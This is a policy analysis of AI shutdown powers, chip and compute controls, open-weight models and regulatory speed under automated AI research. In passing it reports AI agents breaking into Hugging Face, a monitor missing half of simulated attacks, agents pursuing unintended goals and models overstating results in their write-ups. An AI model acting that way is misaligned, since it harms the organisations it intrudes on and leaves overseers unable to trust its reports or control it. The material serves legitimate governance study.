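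Beyond emergency powers, the report proposes a power to cap the compute that companies use for AI research done by AI. Companies would have to disclose how much they use for this. The cap would be the only power in these plans designed to slow a takeoff itself, whether or not a particular model had misbehaved. But it would apply only once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. Campaigners argue in AI Special Session's *Newsom* that this may be too late, and they want the cap imposed now.

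These California proposals are not yet law, and the new legislature takes office on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "real shutdown authority". State senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and evaluations. On 1 December, Governor Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws that have not yet passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

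A California law could have national effect because most leading US developers are based there. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that these companies could not move their researchers elsewhere within months. He thinks Congress is unlikely to override the state's rules soon and sees a court challenge as the larger risk.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
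|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Over $100 million of compute and $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ training calculations | Frontier models | Advanced models from major developers |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk from one of three causes | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | State officials |
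| Possible orders | From blocking one user to full shutdown | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Block release or use | Least restrictive measure, up to a halt |
| Review | Secretary reconsiders, then appeals court | Hearing, then federal courts | The court makes the decision itself | State courts, after the order takes effect |
| Order ends | No date set | After 45 or 90 days, unless renewed | Not reported | When the imminent danger has passed |
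| Maximum daily fine | $20 million | $10 million per violation | Not reported | For the legislature to set |

### The superintelligence ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with specified "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

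Under a ban, Congress makes the main decision in advance and an official enforces it, whereas an emergency power lets the official judge each case. A ban leaves less room for favouritism or hesitation, but it depends heavily on its definitions. If the list of precursor traits is too broad, the law prohibits useful products, and if it is too narrow, developers can work around it. Reason argued in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would cover systems already in use. In the same month, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

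### Objections to emergency powers

Klaassen and Frazier object that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches* that emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers can measure pressure and temperature, but they have no equivalent measurement for an AI model. An official must judge whether a system meets California's standard of "serious risk" or the SAFE AI Act's standard of "serious and immediate danger".

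The AI Kill Switch Act lists more concrete grounds for an order, but some are very broad. One is that an agent pursues a goal its operator did not intend, which could describe an agent that merely deletes the wrong files. METR has documented so many such incidents that the Secretary might have grounds for an order nearly all the time. The main limit would be the proportionality requirement, which courts would have to interpret case by case. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, sets its threshold so high that officials might rarely be able to use the power.

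Legislators can make a vague trigger less dangerous, even without a perfect definition, by requiring officials to defend its use soon afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials have to write down their reasons, prove their case at a hearing and start again after 90 days.

Critics also question what an order would switch off. An AI agent consists of a model and a small program, called a harness, that gives the model its instructions and tools. If a company shuts off the model, the harness can send its requests to another company's model, the law professor Thinh Nguyen told the Arizona Daily Star (*AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*). The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary order the company "at issue" to act, so if the agent moved to a rival's model, officials might have to wait for a new incident there before they could order the rival to block it. Congress could fix this by letting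 one order cover every provider that an agent uses, but such an order still would not reach an open-weight model running on private machines.

Thierer objects that a legal minimum can create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Thierer argues in Reason that strict American approval rules held back the commercial drone industry, which China came to dominate. American law also does not bind Chinese developers.

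This is a reasonable warning about badly written standards, but a weaker argument against a shutdown power. Supporters answer that no law guarantees that companies can switch off their own systems. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A minimum standard lowers safety only if companies would otherwise have done more, and METR's reviews suggest that even a company that publishes detailed risk reports leaves important gaps. The drone comparison fits a licensing system, in which companies need approval before operating, better than a power that officials use after an incident.

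The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that mandatory switches would make critical infrastructure less secure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip with built-in access for officials, which failed after researchers found flaws and the public objected. The comparison only partly fits, because under the House bill the company keeps the switch and the government gets no access to its servers. But a hacker who took over a company's shutdown system could still cut off every hospital and bank that used its models.

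In 2010 a proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech. Every proposal that lets an official act alone carries the risk that a government would abuse such powers.

### The comparison with failing banks

Governments can already take over a private company quickly while its customers keep their service. When a bank fails in the United States, regulators close it and usually appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, to take charge. The FDIC can sell the bank to a competitor or move its business into a temporary "bridge bank" that it controls. Lawyers call this process resolution.

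California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. Over the weekend the government guaranteed all its deposits, and on Monday customers could use their money through a bridge bank with new management. Another bank bought the deposits and loans about two weeks later.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to write plans, often called living wills, for how they could fail without disrupting the economy. EU law likewise requires authorities to identify a bank's critical functions, such as payments, and plan how to keep them going.

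A continuity rule for AI would require each large developer to list the essential services that depend on its models, keep an older approved model ready to replace each one, and practise switching over. Regulators would review the plans before any emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act only calls for the Secretary to consider similar measures, while California's plan focuses on proving that the shutdown itself works.

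Bank regulators also have clearer triggers for intervening. In the United States, once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or take it over. A fixed threshold limits officials' freedom to intervene too early. It also makes delay harder to excuse, which matters because supervisors do hesitate, as Switzerland's did with Credit Suisse. AI regulators have no similar threshold, but they could set deadlines for responding to particular events, such as the theft of a model's weights.

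The comparison with failed banks is weakest on continuity of service. Authorities keep a failed bank's business open because closing it would hurt customers, but a dangerous AI model does damage while it runs, so they would have to replace it with something else. That could be harder than moving deposits to another bank, because software that a hospital built around one model may work badly with another.

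The FDIC can also close a failed bank without relying on its managers. It can remove them, and it has staff who have closed hundreds of banks. Under every AI proposal here, the company itself would carry out the order. If its managers refused or made a mistake, a government without engineers who understood the system could fine the company and go to court, but it would not know how to run the service or shut it down safely.

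## Technical means of stopping training and use

A company's options for carrying out a stop order depend on where the model is. If it runs on the company's own servers, engineers can cut it off at several points, and they already do. If it is still in training, the points of control are the chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that house them. If anyone can download the weights, almost no point of control remains.

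### Stopping a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud provider operates, and users reach it over the internet. The service first checks the user's account. Filters then screen the request, a scheduling program assigns it to a group of chips, and the model writes a reply, which more filters may screen. A model working as an agent also needs passwords or other credentials to use outside tools.

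Engineers can restrict the use of a deployed model in several ways. They can close one user's account or add a filter that blocks a capability for all users. Assigning fewer chips slows the service or limits how many agents can run at once. If engineers revoke an agent's credentials, the model keeps running but can no longer act on other systems. They can also send requests to an older model, provided the company has kept that model's weights and the software that runs it. This rollback does not undo anything the newer model did, and the newer weights stay in the company's storage.

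Businesses can already buy some of these controls. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The article also describes the system OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

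Such a rule helps only if the monitor detects the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 attacks simulated for the test, with ten trials. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that switching off a misbehaving system is fairly straightforward while every copy is in a data centre. They are not sure that anyone could shut the system down if copies had spread to personal computers. The remaining options would then be extreme, such as cutting off parts of the power grid.

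### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, but a single group of a few chips can run the finished model. The largest models can need dozens. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 1.56 terabytes of weights. It needs at least eight of Nvidia's top chips, and one suggested configuration uses 64 or more, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Even 64 chips are less than 1% of the 10,000 that training may take.

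To prevent the training of a new model, a government has to find the few sites with tens of thousands of chips. Once a finished model's weights have spread, preventing its use means finding every group of chips large enough to run it. The 100,000 chips from one large training run could be split into 12,500 groups of eight.

Large-scale use is easier to find than occasional use. A company that wanted thousands of copies of a model to do AI research would need a large data centre, which inspectors might already be watching. Some models also become more capable when they use more computation on each problem. If reaching a dangerous level of capability took a great deal of computation, only large sites could supply it.

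Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. The term covers a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that someone could modify to do either. A model that is good at AI research could qualify even if it could do little harm itself.

### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of these chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds one of the key machines needed to make them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of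 new chips, though this would not affect chips already sold.

The United States uses this leverage through export licences, and the policy can change quickly. In January 2026 it began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three stricter bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would block sales of a more advanced generation of chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

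Large data centres are hard to hide. Each AI chip uses roughly as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, their power lines and the heat they give off. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few such sites, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing.

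Smuggled chips are a bigger problem because they may not appear in any sales record. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to a congressional letter published by Rep. Amo's office. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. It also cites a Reuters report that one intermediary arranged at least $7.5 billion of shipments, an unproven allegation.

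If Anyone Builds It puts the price of Nvidia's H100 chip at about $30,000. At that price, $300 million would buy 10,000 chips, the low end of what Barnett says a frontier training run may need. The real number would be smaller because servers contain other costly parts, and smuggled chips may be spread among many buyers. Nvidia has called the diversion of controlled American products "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing capacity China already has. Even if that is right, a quantity that hardly changes China's total could still be enough for one unmonitored training run.

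Reference servers in known places can help to verify a chip's location by exchanging a signal with it and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of detecting whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic inspections as one acceptable method. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

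The Act would only locate chips and, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out, would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong country. On 30 November Nvidia took a partial step on its own, announcing that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, to use its software for tracking where their processors are.

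A chip's location also does not show who is using it, because a company in one country can rent chips in another. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this. Shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China can need a licence, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator can also need a licence if it starts supplying such a company from chips it already has.

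### Monitoring the work and licensing the chips

A government that wants to halt training without switching off existing services has to tell training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one task for weeks and constantly exchange results. In inference, small groups of chips handle separate user requests. Power use and network traffic can therefore give inspectors some indication of whether a data centre is training a model or running one, without showing them a company's code or its customers' data.

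Training and inference overlap. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which involves a great deal of inference. Barnett warns that future methods might blur the distinction further. Monitoring must also identify the kind of training, because some training must still be allowed, such as small runs or training models for narrow, safe purposes.

Barnett thinks existing monitoring work must move beyond prototypes and demonstrations before governments can rely on it, because it would have to withstand tampering by a state. If rival governments did not trust the monitors, they might have to disconnect the chips entirely. That would prevent forbidden training, but it would also end useful services on the same chips and make a halt much more expensive.

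Another approach is to build the limit into the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence, which a regulator could decline to renew. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Every country with access to the most advanced chips would also have to make sure those chips contained the mechanism.

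*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that includes licences. It also proposes capping the calculations a chip may contribute, limiting how many chips can be connected, and keeping a global register of chips. The paper acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that change the hardware.

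Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to check its licence before going online. He already wanted such a law when he spoke to Reuters about preventing unlicensed chips from starting up.

Barnett and colleagues graded 35 technical measures for a halt by how ready they were in 2025. They rated 15 "high" (no technological hurdle remained), 12 "medium" and 8 "low" (no working prototype existed). The high group included tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and verifiably shutting down chip factories. The low group included restrictions built into chips, and most of the plans they studied depended on at least one measure in that group. A high grade means only that the technology is available, and no government has agreed to shut a chip factory for this purpose.

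| Control | Position in December 2026 | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts, capabilities or agents | In use | One user or use of a hosted model |
| Withdrawing a hosted model or rolling it back | In use | Outside use, though the company keeps the weights |
| Export licences for chips and chipmaking machines | In force, with stricter bills pending | Future growth in some countries' computing power |
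| Location tracking | Software available, and a legal requirement pending | Nothing directly, but it can reveal smuggling |
| Monitoring that tells training from inference | Prototypes and early research | Forbidden training at known sites |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Proposal, though related technology exists | Any work on a licensed chip |
| Proof that a developer has deleted every copy of a model | Unsolved | Later use of a dangerous model |

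### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold works only while dangerous models need more training compute than it allows, and better algorithms steadily reduce that need.

**The hundredfold margin in this example is invented.** Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible first ceiling. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100 times as many today, or 10²⁷. If the compute needed for that level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, the requirement after t years is 100 ÷ gᵗ times the threshold. It reaches the threshold when gᵗ = 100, so

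t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The middle row below uses a value between these two, and the last column shows what happens if regulators start by cutting the threshold to a tenth of its original level.

| Yearly reduction in the compute needed (g) | Time until the 100-fold margin closes | Time if regulators first cut the threshold to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
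| 10 times | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At the slow rate, a legislature might have time to write a law and build an agency to enforce it. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require location checks, which would use up nearly the whole margin at the fast rate. Cutting the threshold to a tenth of its level adds about two years at the slow rate but less than seven months at the fast one.

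A takeoff could also change the rate partway through. Suppose the requirement falls threefold in the first year, leaving a margin of 33, and AI systems then raise the yearly reduction to 60-fold. The margin would close about 1.9 years after the start, but officials who had planned on the old rate would expect it to last 4.2 years.

Regulators can keep lowering the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of abilities and lowering the threshold when a new model matches the previous best with less compute. An expert panel could do this regularly, without waiting for a legislature. The FRONTIER Act would not allow this, because it lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

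Lowering the threshold extends it from a few companies to smaller firms and universities. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model. Restrictions on AI research could slow progress towards that point, but governments would find ideas much harder to inspect than data centres.

Distributed training, in which developers spread one training run over many sites, would also weaken the controls. The run's total compute might exceed the threshold while each site was too small for the rules to cover. Leading AI companies and smaller groups are publishing research on it, partly because it helps them use chips in several places. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller clusters, though Barnett notes that the latter would make tracking harder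 and more intrusive.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. It also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People who download the weights can remove the safeguards.

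How long a restriction on a hosted model remains useful therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

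These figures come from one index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open models in general ability since January 2026 at four months in a May analysis, and their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. AISI had found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap can look wider on tests with secret questions, which developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so open models may trail the true frontier by more than any of these estimates.

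The June order against Anthropic shows how quickly a restriction can lose its value. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. On 4 November, less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on the index that Raschka used. Open models may still be weaker at hacking than Fable 5, because they lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. But no government can now withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro the way Commerce's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

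Restricting closed models for a few months could be worthwhile, though the benefits would be temporary. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Some commentators conclude that restricting closed models is pointless, including the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), but this goes too far if defenders use the time well.

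Hardware requirements add some further delay, because many people who download the largest models cannot run them. Tom's Hardware reported that in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. This protection also weakens with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year.

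Governments could still prohibit the release of new models. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting open releases, but most leading open models are Chinese, and American law does not bind their makers. According to Mozilla, which supports open models, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Open models also have benefits that a ban would remove. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to an AI company, and safety researchers can study its weights directly. A provider or government can't suddenly take it away, as happened to Fable 5's customers. But this permanence is the main problem for a government trying to stop a dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues graded as least ready several measures, including methods that would make a model run only on particular hardware or prevent users from retraining it for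 dangerous purposes.

### How governments could lose control

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could take away the option of restraining AI and sorts them into four groups. The table shows how hard Barnett thinks each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Tampering with chip monitoring, or loss of trust in it | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | None |
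| Effectiveness of the threshold | None | Distributed training; failure of restrictions on research | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people |
| Political feasibility | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | None |

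The pattern mostly reflects what governments can undo. They can repair a monitoring system or reverse a decision about inspections. Collecting chips from thousands of owners would be slow and expensive but possible in principle, whereas nobody can withdraw a better algorithm once researchers know it.

The groups also affect one another. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other developments, including untracked chips, distributed training and better algorithms, could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, a government that had planned only to restrict training also has to control the model's use.

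A developer can delete its model but may be unable to prove to anyone else that no copy remains. Training spreads the weights across many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even secure records of the training process would not rule out a remaining copy, because someone might have extracted the weights from the hardware. This would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider.

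A state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could still fail to convince a rival that it had, and the rival might keep its own model as insurance. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and thinks that creating a dangerous model should lead, at a minimum, to monitoring of what its developer runs. Even that monitoring could start too late if a copy had already left the developer.

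A point of no return is a development after which a government cannot recover a given form of control. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is a fairly clear example. Most others have no visible boundary. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Developers also do not know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may not recognise a boundary until they have crossed it.

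The argument is sound for measures that impose little burden, such as finding out where chips are, because a mistake does little harm. It weakens as measures become more burdensome. If no evidence could show that a threshold is still far away, uncertainty alone would justify almost any restriction. Governments also need some way to decide when a measure has become unnecessary.

### Whether the controls are too intrusive or too weak

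The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Chip Security Act's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, though they put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that supports the bill, says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Nvidia now requires tracking software from some foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible. This is much weaker evidence that chips could be made to refuse to run without a licence, because such chips need stronger protection against tampering.

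Foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to Washington and choose another supplier. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the risk of driving customers away from American technology, which would defeat the purpose of the tracking. The risk is greater for chips that need a licence to run, because the licence issuer could switch off a foreign hospital's or bank's computers. It is smaller while American-designed chips are much better than the alternatives, so the controls may become less effective as competitors improve.

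Other critics worry about the reach of the state, because a lasting halt might require governments to restrict publication, interview researchers regularly and track where they work. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". They reply that controlling dangerous models after release would be far more invasive, because officials would have to monitor small groups of chips and perhaps personal computers, so monitoring a few hundred large data centres now could prevent broader surveillance later. This reply persuades only people who expect dangerous models to arrive. For anyone who doubts that they will, early monitoring is an extra intrusion, and the strongest case is for the measures that affect the fewest people, such as recording large chip sales.

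The last objection is that determined companies and states will get round any control. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that an imperfect ban would still slow progress, since most researchers don't want to break the law and illegal projects would lose money and colleagues. Whether that is enough depends on the control's purpose. A government that wants six more months to test models and repair software can tolerate some smuggled chips, because most development would still slow down. The same control could be inadequate for preventing anyone from ever building a particular kind of system, because one successful hidden project would defeat that aim.

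## Whether public institutions can act in time

Adopting these controls usually takes a government longer than an AI company takes to replace its models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. ChatGPT came out in between, and lawmakers had to add those rules during negotiations because the original proposal had none. California was quicker, but it still needed two bills and took from February 2024 to September 2025 to adopt its rules.

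Bills in the US Congress lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year term. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, both introduced in July 2026, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Courts also move slowly. The June order ended before any judge had ruled on it.

Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend holds, the horizon will be about 10 times as long in one year and about 100 times as long in two.

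| Step | Time it takes | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical incident under California's SB 53 | 15 days | 1.1 times |
| Life of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 45 days | 1.3 times |
| Gap between Anthropic's July position and METR's review of its automated research | 113 days | 2 times |
| Yearly update of definitions under the AI Kill Switch Act | 1 year | 10 times |
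| Passing a law during one Congress | 2 years | 100 times |

At that rate, public models would handle 270-hour tasks (nearly seven working weeks) in late 2027. By late 2028 they would handle 2,700-hour tasks (well over a year of full-time work). A law written for today's models would then apply to very different ones, though a tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous.

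The emergency procedures in the table are fast enough to keep up with rapid AI development. But creating them during an emergency would take too long, so states have to do it beforehand.

### Why the trend may not hold

The measurements are imprecise. In April, before METR introduced its harder tasks, Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year of growth at the current rate.

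The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR chose mainly self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. Its baseline times come from people with little background on each problem, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

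METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, which helps explain the rapid gains in coding and mathematics, but a choice of research direction can't be checked so quickly.

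Data from inside the companies shows the same gap. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a time horizon of a few hours on the company's own research, perhaps a tenth of the best result on METR's tasks. If time horizons on real work were a tenth as long but grew at the same rate, they would be only a year behind.

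The rate may be slower, however. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to simple extrapolation, but it covers only a few months and includes little data from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest speed-up.

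METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and because the growth had shown no sign of slowing. These are good reasons to expect the trend to continue for a while, but weaker ones for a two-year forecast. The growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research that produces it.

### How automated research shortens the time to react

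Chan and colleagues think fully automated research could speed up progress tenfold, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. By the time a 45-day order expired, the field would have made more than a year's worth of progress at today's pace, and a company that reported to a regulator every three months would make about two and a half years' worth between reports.

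Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at similar running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers.

Automating AI research would make oversight harder even if the regulator were fast. People who no longer do the research lose chances to notice mistakes, and eventually the expertise to recognise them, so an inspector would learn less from interviewing staff. A system with goals its developers did not intend could also corrupt the training of its successor.

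Some defences cannot speed up as much as the threats they counter. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. In response, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. The near-doubling rules out the strongest claim about compute, that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without more chips. A shortage of chips could still slow progress later.

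How much time public institutions have depends largely on how large AI research experiments need to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Companies could help settle this by disclosing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

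### Evidence of limits

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a harder part of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models were given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

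This is one task, and the companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, the result suggests that the models tested were much better at carrying out research than at having original ideas. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a reason for officials to be cautious about relying on AI-written reports.

A different kind of limit comes from the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent system can choose better experiments but cannot make each experiment run faster. In Luuk's model, a system picks the best available idea with probability b and otherwise picks at random. If a share s of the ideas would work, its chance of picking a useful one is

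b + (1 − b) × s

If one idea in ten works, a very capable system (b = 0.9) has a 0.91 chance of advancing and an ordinary one (b = 0.1) has a 0.19 chance, so the capable system advances 4.8 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred works, it advances 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 times, however hard the problem is.

Luuk also ran simulations in which a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even a system that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish the physical research, compared with 9.4 for the digital research.

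The ceiling follows from the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of experiment. A system that invented a quicker test would avoid this limit. Luuk also accepts that the argument is weakest for purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. Its closest equivalent to a slow physical experiment is a long training run, and companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

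Luuk's argument is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff inside an AI company, but better evidence that governments would have some time between a takeoff and any new drugs, materials or weapons that result. They would have much less time to prepare for cyberattacks.

### Triggers set in advance

US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The exchanges stopped trading this way four times in March 2020.

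A legislature could do the same for AI by choosing a measurement, the level at which a rule takes effect, and what the company must then do. An official would only confirm the reading. This is faster and leaves less room for favouritism than the emergency powers now before Congress, under which the official also has to judge the danger and choose a remedy.

The best measurements of AI research are held inside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI makes and how quickly training becomes more efficient. They find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used for internal research or don't specify what to report. OpenAI also thinks the law should require companies to publish indicators of AI self-improvement.

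The measurement would have to be precise enough to show whether the legal threshold had been crossed. METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold were a doubling, the company could argue that it had not been reached and the regulator that it had. The law would need to specify whose estimate counts and what happens when the range includes the threshold.

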